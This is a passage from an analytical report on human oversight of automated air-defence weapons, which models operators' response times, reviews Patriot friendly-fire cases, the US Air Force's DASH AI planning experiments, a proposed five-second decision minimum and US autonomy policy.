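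Researchers also need to choose which data to hold back for testing. If they train a model on half of each crew's trials and test it on the other half, it may succeed by learning those crews' habits. Holding back whole crews tests whether the model works for other crews, and holding back a whole type of fault tests whether it can predict the response to something new. A model of rare deviations needs both tests, since the next accident will probably involve a different crew and a different fault.

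### A fair test on a past shootdown

A researcher could build a model without any data from the loss of the Tornado, then test it on that engagement. The model's rules and numbers could come from pre-war training records, interviews and simulator trials. The researcher would then freeze the model, give it the information the operators had, and record its prediction.

Keeping the case out of the model is difficult because anyone who models Patriot crews probably knows the story. A modeller might add a rule about aircraft that resemble anti-radiation missiles without admitting, or even realising, where the idea came from. As a precaution, one team can build the model while another prepares the test cases, disguising them and mixing them with others.

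The model should also predict the many correct decisions. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Those cases are useful because a model that always predicts firing would get all six wrong. The same article says a Patriot system targeted a third coalition aircraft. That case would be useful only if the researcher knew whether the crew had held fire or something else had ended the engagement.

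Because simple accuracy hides rare errors, it is better to ask each model for a probability in every case and multiply together the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. The table does this for a hypothetical set of 1,000 friendly aircraft, of which crews shoot down one:

| Model | Chance of a shootdown it gives | Probability of the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes never happen | 0 in every case | 0 |
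| All cases are equally risky | 0.1% in every case | 0.00037 |
| Crews are always dangerous | 20% in every case | Almost 0 |
| Some cases are riskier | 20% in the real shootdown, 0.1% in the others | 0.074 |

The last model did 200 times better than the second because it picked out the dangerous case without raising false alarms about the rest. This result is strong evidence only if the researcher fixed the predictions in advance. Someone who tries hundreds of models after seeing the answer can expect one of them to pick out the right case by luck.

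For the F/A-18, the model would also have to predict that the director would misunderstand his own order. If the simulated director fires because he trusts the missile label, the model predicts the correct outcome for the wrong reason.

A future incident would be an even better test because nobody could have used it to build the model, but researchers would have to wait for a reliable account of the cause. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* linked the 2026 loss of American jets to concerns about automated weapons before investigators had established what happened. Later reports blamed a fighter pilot, so testing a model of a missile-battery crew on that incident could give a meaningless result.

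### Do simulators reveal how crews behave in combat?

Most of these methods need data from simulators or exercises, where nobody dies if the crew is wrong. Researchers therefore have to judge how closely crews' behaviour there resembles their behaviour in combat.

Patriot provides some evidence that tests can reveal the problems behind rare events before they happen. Hawley found that many of the human problems behind the 2003 shootdowns had begun to appear in earlier tests, but officials dismissed them as isolated training issues. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's classification errors, and never tested whether they could. When it tested new software after the war, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns recurred, as did conditions such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

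This evidence has two weaknesses. Hawley reviewed the old tests already knowing which problems had mattered in combat, and he does not say how many other warnings proved wrong. The crews in the later test had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so they may have made some of their errors because they did not know the software well. Hawley warns that poor preparation makes test results less valid.

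The main reason for doubting simulators is that they don't make crews fear for their lives. Whaley and colleagues describe extreme stress, including a feeling of physical danger, as different in kind from ordinary high stress, and say that most people perform drastically worse under it. If that is right, researchers cannot find out how a terrified crew behaves by making a simulator exercise slightly harder. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar may stop considering other explanations, even if the same people questioned the label calmly in training.

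The direction of the error is also hard to predict. A crew in a simulated engagement may fire too readily because no real pilot will die, or wait too long because they are in no danger themselves. Being watched by evaluators may make them more careful than usual, and knowing that the exercise must contain a trick may make them more suspicious. These effects could partly cancel out in one scenario and add up in another.

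Researchers who use driving simulators distinguish absolute validity, where the simulator gives the same numbers as the road, from relative validity, where it correctly shows which condition is worse. Weapon simulators may have relative validity for many questions. If crews with a new display accept half as many wrong labels in the simulator, the display may well help in combat, even if the error rates there are different. But fear could reverse the result if the display helps only people calm enough to read it.

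The best evidence would come from comparing console recordings of the same crews in simulators and in combat. Outside researchers are unlikely to get those recordings soon. Bennett and colleagues say that detailed records of military behaviour are not routinely available and that existing ones are typically classified.

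## How much time an operator needs as engagements get shorter

An operator who sees that a shot would be a mistake has to stop it before the decision window closes. Researchers can estimate how long the window lasts and how long the operator needs, then work out how often a response would come in time.

### Time available and time needed

Faster weapons reduce the operator's decision time more than proportionally, because some steps take the same time whatever the target's speed. Suppose a radar first detects an object 30 kilometres away, the computer needs 5 seconds to form a track and label it, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the object. At 250 metres per second, the object arrives in 120 seconds, which leaves 105 seconds to decide. At six times that speed, 1,500 metres per second, it arrives in 20 seconds, which leaves only 5 seconds to decide, a twenty-first of the time.

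An operator can have more time to cancel a mistaken shot than to authorise one, because a Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight. In this example, that could add as much as 10 seconds.

The operator's response has five steps. The table divides an invented response of about 8 seconds between them.

| Step | What takes the time | Seconds | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looking at the right track when its speed or course changes | 2 | A graph of recent changes, or an alert |
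| Understanding | Finding an explanation that fits | 3 | Evidence gathered on one screen, and practice with similar cases |
| Deciding | Weighing the risks of firing and holding fire | 1 | Rules that the crew has discussed beforehand |
| Communicating | Telling the commander or the person at the controls | 1.5 | Short, practised phrases and fewer people in the chain |
| Acting | Finding and using the control | 0.5 | Drill and a simple control |

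A better display mainly shortens the first two steps. Cowen and Williams describe a Navy display that listed a ship-defence team's completed, current and upcoming tasks, so that operators spent less effort searching for information. They do not say how many seconds it saved. An alert can also help operators notice a deviation sooner, but only if its designer foresaw that deviation. Practice helps operators use controls and recognise familiar patterns faster, but it helps less with a fault they have never met.

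Neither can shorten a delay outside the operator's control. In the invented interview about a slowing track, the neighbouring unit took 25 seconds to identify the jet, so a crew with only 10 seconds could not have used that check.

### The chance of responding in time

The same operator will respond faster on some occasions than on others. Response times usually cluster around a typical value, with a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution has this shape, and some methods of human reliability analysis use it. The probability of a response within a window of t seconds is

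P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln m)/s)

where T is the time the operator takes, m is the median time, s measures the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value.

For a hypothetical operator with a median response time of 8 seconds and a spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of responses take between 5 and 13 seconds. The probability of responding within a 10-second window is Φ((ln 10 − ln 8)/0.5) ≈ Φ(0.45), or about 0.67. The table compares this operator with one for whom surprise doubles the median response time, and with one whose display halves the time spent noticing and understanding.

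| Operator | Median response | 20-second window | 10-second window | 5-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 8 s | 97% | 67% | 17% |
| Surprised | 16 s | 67% | 17% | 1% |
| Better display | 5.5 s | Over 99% | 88% | 42% |

The chance of responding in time depends only on the ratio of the window to the median response time, so doubling the median lowers that chance as much as halving the window. The better display raises it by only about 3 percentage points with a 20-second window, but by 25 points with a 5-second one.

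These medians are assumptions, and the pilot experiments did not test whether surprise doubles a weapon crew's response time.

The calculation also assumes that the operator eventually notices the problem. The invented operator in the signal-detection example caught 44 per cent of wrong labels. If that operator also had a median response time of 8 seconds, the chance of catching an error in time would be about 43 per cent (0.44 × 0.97) with a 20-second window and about 8 per cent with a 5-second one. A longer window could not raise the chance above 44 per cent unless it also helped the operator notice more errors.

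People may also work differently when they know time is short. A crew might respond within 5 seconds by skipping the check that would have revealed a mistake. A researcher therefore could not assume that the median response time from a 20-second exercise applies to a 5-second engagement, and would need to measure both speed and accuracy in each.

### Measured times and claimed times

Public sources give few measured times for real engagements, and more often give estimates or general statements about what a system can do. Some of the shortest times come from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Its *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* says active protection systems, which defend vehicles against rockets and missiles, respond in milliseconds.

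| Engagement | Reported time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from first report to decision | Investigators' estimate, with recorded data |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute to decide, or less than 10 seconds | British inquiry for the first figure, Hawley for the second |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | About a minute between the two launches | Investigation |
| Patriot in automatic mode | About 15 seconds to reject a shot | Estimate in Cummings and colleagues |
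| Defence against rockets and mortars | Seconds after radar detection | Statement by ARI |
| Active protection of vehicles | Milliseconds | Statement by ARI |

The estimated chance of a timely response depends heavily on which source's time for the Tornado is used. The hypothetical operator with a median response time of 8 seconds would almost certainly respond in time if given a minute, but would fail to do so about one time in three if given 10 seconds.

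Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are one reason to expect operators to have less time to respond. Cowen and Williams project response times approaching zero against these weapons, but they give no measured engagement times. The time available would also depend on how far away the sensors detected the weapon.

Large numbers of slow targets can create the same pressure. Suppose 20 drones approach together and the crew has 60 seconds to deal with them. One person who needs 8 seconds to assess each drone can assess only seven. To assess all 20, that person would have to average no more than 3 seconds per drone.

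AI can increase the number of decisions in a similar way. According to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, and people still validate them. At that rate, with one reviewer on duty at a time, day and night, each target would get about 50 seconds. This calculation doesn't show how many reviewers Ukraine actually has or how long they take.

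Witnesses at a US congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested how much time AI can save in planning military operations. Its two-week experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), brought together software developers and military personnel. Participants worked on plans that normally take minutes to make, so the results do not measure how quickly a crew can reject a wrong missile label.

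*Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2025) describes the first experiment, held in April 2025 with American and Canadian personnel. The software helped people determine which actions against a target or other object were possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force claimed that AI made this work seven times as fast without adding errors.

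#### Choosing a weapon

In the second experiment, in summer 2025, seven teams built software to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". It also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though one adjustment would reportedly have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

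Major General Robert Claude gave a more cautious account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in about 8 seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Its mistakes were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather.

The AI was about 400 times as fast per plan. But if a person needs 30 seconds to check each of the ten plans, the whole process takes just over 5 minutes, and the advantage falls to about tenfold. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Checking 6,000 at the same rate would take 50 hours. A commander would need to look at only a few, but would depend on the software to choose them.

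#### Planning an operation

American, Canadian and British personnel took part in the third experiment, in September 2025, which covered complete plans for problems such as an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

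The comparison put the people at a disadvantage in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, and the developers of the best tool had reworked all of it into a form their software could use.

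The 48 per cent therefore does not show how well experienced planners perform in a familiar job. The 97 per cent is for the best tool only, and it came after human preparation that an unexpected event might not allow. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that the task was one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces could carry out.

#### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks. The first results also pointed to faster decisions, but analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. Part of the gain may have come from a week's practice, and developers were improving the tools during the experiment.

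Another experiment followed in July, with an operational crew led by a US Space Force officer. Henley describes it as a success in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* but gives no figures for speed or error. The 2026 accounts therefore do not show whether crews working at the new pace can catch the subtle mistakes that Claude described.

The Air Force also uses the usual terms differently. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that with a human on the loop, the computer prepares and ranks recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. Most discussions of weapons would call this a human in the loop if the machine has to wait for those decisions.

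### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt, and armed forces could set a longer minimum.

ARI bases the figure mainly on research into drivers taking back control from automated cars. It says that people with less than about 3 seconds cannot form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that understanding improves until about 7 seconds, after which extra time helps less. For an upper limit, it cites research in which position data about 10 seconds old made it harder to identify friendly forces.

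The driving research supports some minimum time, but gives little reason to choose 5 seconds over 7, since ARI says understanding is still improving at 5 seconds. ARI also acknowledges that driving is only an analogy. A driver looks at a road and other cars, while a weapon operator may have to infer an object's identity from changing numbers. The research on old position data is a poor basis for an upper limit, because a crew can keep receiving new data while it thinks.

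ARI's use of the Tornado case also weakens its argument. It says an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which suggests that 5 seconds would not be enough. It replies that 5 seconds is the lower end of the range in which judgement is possible, and that operators also need training and a display that explains the recommendation. It does not claim that the rule would have saved the Tornado.

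The invented operator with a median of 8 seconds would respond within 5 seconds only 17 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance, the required window is

t = m × e^(1.645s) ≈ 18 seconds

With the same spread of response times, an operator would have a 95 per cent chance of responding within 5 seconds only if the median response time were about 2.2 seconds. According to ARI, that is too short to gain even a basic understanding of an unfamiliar situation.

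A 5-second pause could still be useful if the operator already understood the situation. ARI would start the pause when the machine recommends an attack. An officer who has watched a track for two minutes may need only a moment to confirm or reject the recommendation, but one who was attending to something else would have to complete all five steps. Also requiring the display to show the track and the evidence for its label before the pause started would help the second officer more than the pause alone.

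ARI would apply the 5-second rule to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft, but exempt time-critical defences against incoming munitions. The Patriot computer had labelled the Tornado as an incoming missile. If the computer's label determined whether the exemption applied, the rule would not protect a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile. Congress could instead exempt whole systems, but it would then have to decide whether the need to stop ballistic missiles justified exempting Patriot when aircraft were nearby.

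The wording would also have to specify what happens if the operator does not respond. ARI describes its proposal as making human approval the normal requirement, but a delay alone could leave the operator with only a veto. In the example, the operator misses the 5-second deadline 83 per cent of the time, so the rule for non-response would determine the outcome of most engagements.

### Would an adversary act first?

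Critics of a minimum time argue that an enemy without one would gain an advantage. According to another opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a side that lets machines decide can act orders of magnitude faster than one that waits for people. Human review can then be a disadvantage as well as a safeguard.

The essay's main evidence comes from cybersecurity. It cites a tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. This shows that attackers have become much faster in cybersecurity, but not that a 5-second pause would lose an air battle. The essay treats lethal weapons as a harder case because a mistake can kill people and can't be reversed.

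ARI accepts that a delay could help China or Russia if their weapons had none, but argues that American forces already cope with slow communications and that existing air defences leave supervisors some time to intervene. Its exemptions and waivers are meant to cover cases where a delay of even a few seconds would do too much harm.

The delay matters more in shorter engagements. Five seconds adds less than half a per cent to a 19-minute planning process, but takes up a third of a 15-second window. The objection is therefore weak for most planned attacks but strong for last-moment defence, where ARI would allow exemptions.

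The delay also depends on how the rule applies to several targets. If a machine recommends 20 attacks at once and the 5-second pauses run together, the total delay is 5 seconds, but the operator has an average of a quarter of a second for each target. If the pauses run one after another, the operator has the full 5 seconds for each target, but the last attack must wait 100 seconds. A rule could therefore appear to add little delay because it gives the operator almost no time for judgement.

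The value of a delay also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a 5-second pause lets an operator stop 17 per cent of wrong shots without stopping any right ones, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting an attack through. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the delay does more good than harm only if it lets through fewer than about 1 in 5,800 real attacks. If two in eleven are wrong, as in the American Patriot engagements of 2003, that limit rises to almost 4 per cent of real attacks. An army needs to know its machine's error rate to work out which limit applies.

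The essay on speed also argues that a reviewer who cannot assess a recommendation slows the machine down without making it safer. It proposes either giving the reviewer enough time and a narrow enough task to do a real review, or admitting that the machine is making the decision. This is a good argument against token approval, but not against a delay long enough for an operator to catch mistakes.

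### When nobody can react in time

Some defensive engagements are already too fast for a person to judge each shot. If an active protection system has only milliseconds to stop a rocket, its crew cannot approve the interception in time, however good their display or training. A crew facing many drones may also lack the time to judge each one, even though it could have judged any one of them alone.

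According to the essay on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's 2023 directive permits weapons to select and engage targets under human supervision in time-critical defence, especially to protect bases and vehicles from massed attacks. The essay cites Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as a weapon that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. It argues that requiring approval could lead to more deaths during a mass attack, and that people should exercise their judgement earlier, when they design the system and set its rules.

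Cowen and Williams take a similar position. They want operators to approve actions actively, except when the time to respond is close to zero.

Earlier decisions can allow much more time. If a commander learns at 10 o'clock that friendly jets will return at 11, the commander has an hour to tell the crews and change the system's settings. But those changes rely on a forecast. The jets may return early, with damaged IFF equipment, or by a different route, and settings chosen to protect them may leave a gap for an attacker.

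People may also have time to intervene between shots even when they cannot judge each one. Gettysburg's two launches were about a minute apart. An operator with a median response time of 8 seconds who recognised the mistake at the first launch would almost certainly have had time to call for a halt before the second. The call would have helped only if the people controlling the weapons had heard and obeyed it.

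## Dividing decisions between the operator and the machine

When a crew can judge only some of its targets, the machine should refer the ones where human review is most useful. A model of the operator can help a designer choose these targets, because it predicts where a person is likely to catch a mistake and where review would only add delay.

In a hypothetical case, a coastal battery protects a port, and its computer labels an approaching track as a cruise missile because the object is fast, low and not responding to IFF. The track then slows and turns along the route that friendly jets use to return to a nearby base. If it is a missile, the battery must fire within 40 seconds of the turn to save the port. A neighbouring unit can check the object on its own radar, which takes 25 seconds. The operator takes 8 seconds to respond, the median used in earlier examples.

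### Which tracks the machine refers to a person

If the operator has to approve every track, the rare errors are mixed in with thousands of routine requests. A program could instead compare each label with the flight path and refer only the tracks where the two conflict. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong, and the program flags 90 per cent of wrong labels and 2 per cent of right ones. In 100,000 tracks, it would refer 90 wrong labels and about 2,000 right ones, so about one referred label in 23 would be wrong.

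The operator in the signal-detection example caught 44 of 100 wrong labels and questioned nearly 1,600 correct ones. With this referral rule, the same operator would catch 86 and question about 800. Errors are more common among the referred tracks, so weaker evidence justifies an objection (β falls from 10 to about 0.22).

The calculation assumes that the operator has evidence of a different kind from the program's, such as the neighbouring unit's radar. If the operator can see only the turn that triggered the referral, they will sort the referred tracks less accurately and the gain will be smaller.

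A referral must also leave the operator enough time. In the invented case, the operator must call the neighbouring unit within 15 seconds to get an answer before the 40 seconds run out, and would manage this about 90 per cent of the time. With a 30-second window, the operator would have to call within 5 seconds and would manage this only 17 per cent of the time. The designer could therefore have the machine request the check as soon as it finds the conflict. The operator can then use the 25-second wait for an answer to work out what the track might be.

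Ten of the 100 wrong labels never reach the operator under this rule, and a crew may come to assume that an unflagged track is safe. The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 looked like a ballistic missile, so comparing its label with its path would probably not have flagged it. Crews still need a way to question tracks that the machine has not flagged.

### What happens if nobody answers

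The designer must also decide whether the machine holds or fires by default when the operator doesn't respond in time. With 40 seconds available, this operator will nearly always respond, so the default will rarely apply. With 10 seconds, a third of responses come too late, and the default determines the outcome. This would happen even more often under the proposed five-second minimum.

About 22 referred labels are right for each one that is wrong. If every wrongly labelled track is a friendly aircraft, and the machine has no other information about the track, holding fire is the better default only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 22 times as bad as letting a missile through. If a second battery nearer the port would stop nine in ten of the missiles the first lets through, that threshold falls to about two. An engineer can calculate these thresholds, but how to weigh a pilot's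 life against the people in the port is a question for commanders and the law.

The best default may therefore differ from track to track. But if the machine fires on some tracks when nobody responds and holds fire on others, the crew could forget which rule applies, much as the director in the F/A-18 case lost track of which mode his batteries were in. The console should at least show, beside each referred track, what will happen if nobody acts and when.

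### What the operator sees

An alert would help an operator who overlooks the turn, but it adds little for one who has noticed the turn and decided that the missile is manoeuvring. The second operator needs a display that offers a rival explanation and a check that can distinguish between the two explanations.

For the invented track, an evidence panel like the one in the TADMUS display could set speed, low height and the missing IFF reply against the loss of speed and the turn along the return route. It could also show that the neighbouring unit's reading is due in 25 seconds. It should show where each item came from, because both signs of a returning jet come from the same radar track and could be false if the computer has joined echoes from two objects.

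A test of the display would have to include real missiles that turn. Otherwise, a display that made crews hold fire on everything would get a perfect score. Researchers should also record whether the crew started the check.

### What the commander decides beforehand

With an hour's notice of the returning jets, the commander can set a corridor and a period in which the battery may not fire automatically, decide what to do about an aircraft in the corridor that doesn't answer IFF, and arrange for another battery to cover the gap. The crew then has to apply a decision the commander has already made during the 40 seconds.

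An enemy who learns about the corridor can send a missile along it. The commander can make this harder by requiring a second sign, such as a radio call at a set point, but a damaged jet may be unable to give it. It would also be safer to keep the corridor open until the base has confirmed each landing. If it closed because someone mistakenly believed that everyone had landed, as happened with the belief aboard USS Gettysburg, the last jets would be exposed.

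### Measuring the operator's contribution

These choices can leave an operator with a great deal of influence or almost none. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that influence. The paper defines responsibility as a person's causal contribution to what the system does, which is separate from legal or moral blame.

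ResQu uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

An outcome that is equally likely to be "fire" or "hold" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that never varies has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that classifies tracks and leaves the final choice to a person, the human share is

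Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's classification and Z is whether the weapon fires. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y. A share of 0 means that the machine's classification fully determines the outcome, and a share of 1 means that the outcome does not depend on it at all.

Suppose the machine recommends firing on half of all tracks. An operator approves or rejects each shot by hand but overrides only one recommendation in 100, split equally between recommendations to fire and recommendations not to fire. H(Z) is then 1 bit, and H(Z|Y) is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits. The operator's share, H(Z|Y)/H(Z), is about 8 per cent. An operator who always agrees with the machine has a share of 0, despite having personally approved every shot.

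The table applies the formula to this operator and some others, all with the same machine.

| Operator | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% |
| Goes against one recommendation in 100 | 8% |
| Stops the only wrong shot in 1,000 tracks and otherwise agrees | 1% |
| Always agrees, but answers a third of firing requests too late, and the machine holds on silence | 50% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 100% |

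ResQu averages over all tracks, most of them routine, so the operator who saves the friendly jet has a share of only 1 per cent. The operator who decides by tossing a coin has the highest share, but would make disastrous decisions. ResQu can show that a person has little influence, but not whether that influence is beneficial.

The slow operator's 50 per cent share comes from delay, because the formula assigns to the person any variation that the machine's classification does not explain. If the machine instead fired when the operator did not answer in time, the same operator's share would be 0. Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, so they find that keeping a person in the loop or on the loop can give the same share, but this holds only while the operator answers in time.

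They also calculated the human share for an ideal operator who weighs all the evidence correctly and knows how good the machine is. The person and the machine each observe a different property of the target. If the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20 per cent; above three times, it is close to 0. An operator whose priorities differ greatly from the designers' relies less on the machine, even when the machine is much better at classifying. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough difference in priorities raises the human share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

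Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute little unless they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. For the coastal battery, a link to the neighbouring unit's radar is therefore more useful than a second approval button. They also warn that people kept in the loop only to satisfy a regulation may take the blame for outcomes they could barely affect.

A designer could make the measure more useful by calculating it separately for doubtful tracks and reporting it alongside the crew's errors. If the machine recommends firing on every referred track and the operator stops some of the shots, the human share for those tracks is 100 per cent, because the machine's constant recommendation explains none of the variation. The error figures then show whether the operator stopped the right shots.

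### Carrying expert judgement into the machine

When nobody can answer in time, the machine has to act on a decision people made earlier. The simplest such decision is a hold-fire condition taken from interviews with experts. An experienced officer might explain that a missile rarely slows and turns along the return route. Engineers could turn this into a rule that if a track labelled as a missile does both, the machine does not fire automatically and asks the neighbouring unit. They would then have to adjust and test the rule on recordings of jets and missiles.

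Every such condition will also prevent the weapon from firing at some real missiles. If each of 20 conditions wrongly blocks fire on one missile in 200, and they do so independently, together they block fire on almost 10 per cent. Designers who add a condition after every accident may therefore produce a weapon that fails to defend the port.

The philosopher Kate Devitt proposes a more formal arrangement, the advance control directive, in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Before an operation, people deliberate and authorise what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise it properly. For the coastal battery, an advance control directive could record the corridor, the default on silence, the reasons for both,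 and the name of the commander responsible for them.

The medical comparison is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander decides about pilots and the people in the port. With either kind of directive, the person who signs it may not have imagined the situation that arises. A commander can reduce this risk by limiting the directive to a short period and a small area, but that means renewing it often.

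DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created its In the Moment programme for decisions where trusted experts disagree, chiefly in medical triage. The programme measures the attributes behind a person's choices and tries to build software that decides in a similar way. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues describe 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and whether a patient deserves priority on moral grounds. They used written instructions to steer open language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral towards a chosen attribute.

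Their result suggests that developers can adjust a model's choices to reflect particular priorities, at least on written questions. It does not show that patients would do better, and it provides little evidence about weapons. The models are also old now. But the approach has one advantage for air defence, because somebody must openly set the trade-off between the jet and the port. In a hold-fire rule, the same choice can be hidden in a number that an engineer picked.

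### Objections to imitating experts

A machine that imitates experts may copy their mistakes, as one modelled on the Patriot crews of 2003 would. Developers can remove decisions that later proved wrong, but in many cases nobody knows what the tracked object was, and a poor decision can look good because it happened to turn out well.

A model that imitates experts can still be more accurate than they are. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to clinical psychologists' diagnoses and found that the formulas were generally somewhat more accurate than the psychologists. This is because people weigh the same evidence differently from day to day, and a formula removes that random inconsistency. It still reproduces any bias that the experts share.

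A designer can also limit the damage from errors in a model of the experts' judgement by letting the model veto shots but not initiate them. The machine would still need its ordinary grounds for firing. The model could copy the experts' excessive caution and let some missiles through, but it could not make the machine fire on a jet that it would otherwise not have fired on. This seems the most defensible use of such a model while its errors remain poorly understood.

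Experts may also disagree. Suppose ten experienced officers see the invented track, and six would hold while four would fire. A model that learns the majority answer will hold every time and give no sign that the case was close. The designer could instead have the machine refer such tracks to the crew. If there is no time for that, the commander has to choose beforehand which group the machine will follow.

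The hardest objection to answer is that experts can list only the exceptions they foresee. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg will ignore the formula, but nobody would have thought to include broken legs in it. Similarly, a crew might learn by telephone that an airliner with an emergency is heading for the port, but the machine has no input for telephone calls.

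Designers can add a general rule to hold fire on any track that matches no known pattern. This would catch some surprises but delay the response whenever an enemy uses a new missile. Neither the rule nor a crew without another source of information would catch a false track that perfectly matches a missile's pattern.

Researchers could withhold whole types of fault from the experts who write the conditions, then compare how a crew alone, a machine using those conditions, and the two together handle the withheld faults. The test would still include only faults that somebody had imagined.

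### One judgement per attack, or control spread over time

Some governments and lawyers hold that people control automated weapons through planning, testing and command as well as at the console. A United Nations expert group has discussed the same idea, and its chair asked whether people can, in some situations, exercise judgement before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Small Wars Journal reports a related dispute about whether checks that engineers build into a weapon can count as human oversight.

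Others want a person to judge each attack. The British campaign group Article 36 called in 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Supporters of human control argue that nobody can meet these requirements before the circumstances of the attack are known.

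If the jets in the invented case return early, the commander's corridor may not yet be in force. A person with 40 seconds and a neighbour's radar can make up for that gap, but someone with 5 seconds and no other source of information almost certainly cannot, and would probably just approve the machine's choice. Supporters of individual judgement can reply that commanders should not use such a weapon where friendly or civil aircraft fly, which would restrict where it is used instead of how its choices are approved. That reply is consistent, but it could leave a port near an airfield without a defence against the fastest missiles.

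When control is spread out, everyone can assume that somebody else is exercising it. The US Army did this when it relied on operators to make up for Patriot's classification errors. In the invented engagement, planning and testing would count as control only if someone had considered a silent jet on the return route and recorded what the battery should do.

The two views are compatible when there is enough time, because a commander can set the corridor and a crew can still judge each track inside it. They conflict only when there is too little time for a person to judge, and an operator model can help estimate that limit.

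### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, with no requirement for manual control or a human in the loop. On that reading, nobody would have to approve the coastal battery's shot, provided that a commander had properly decided to use the automatic mode there.

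The directive also requires operators and commanders to have training and procedures that help them understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. For the coastal battery, such tests would surely have to include tracks whose label and path conflict. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate and does not specify how often a crew must catch a wrong label.

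The latest public version of the directive dates from January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. That deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by late November 2026, so it is uncertain whether the 2023 wording still applies in full. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

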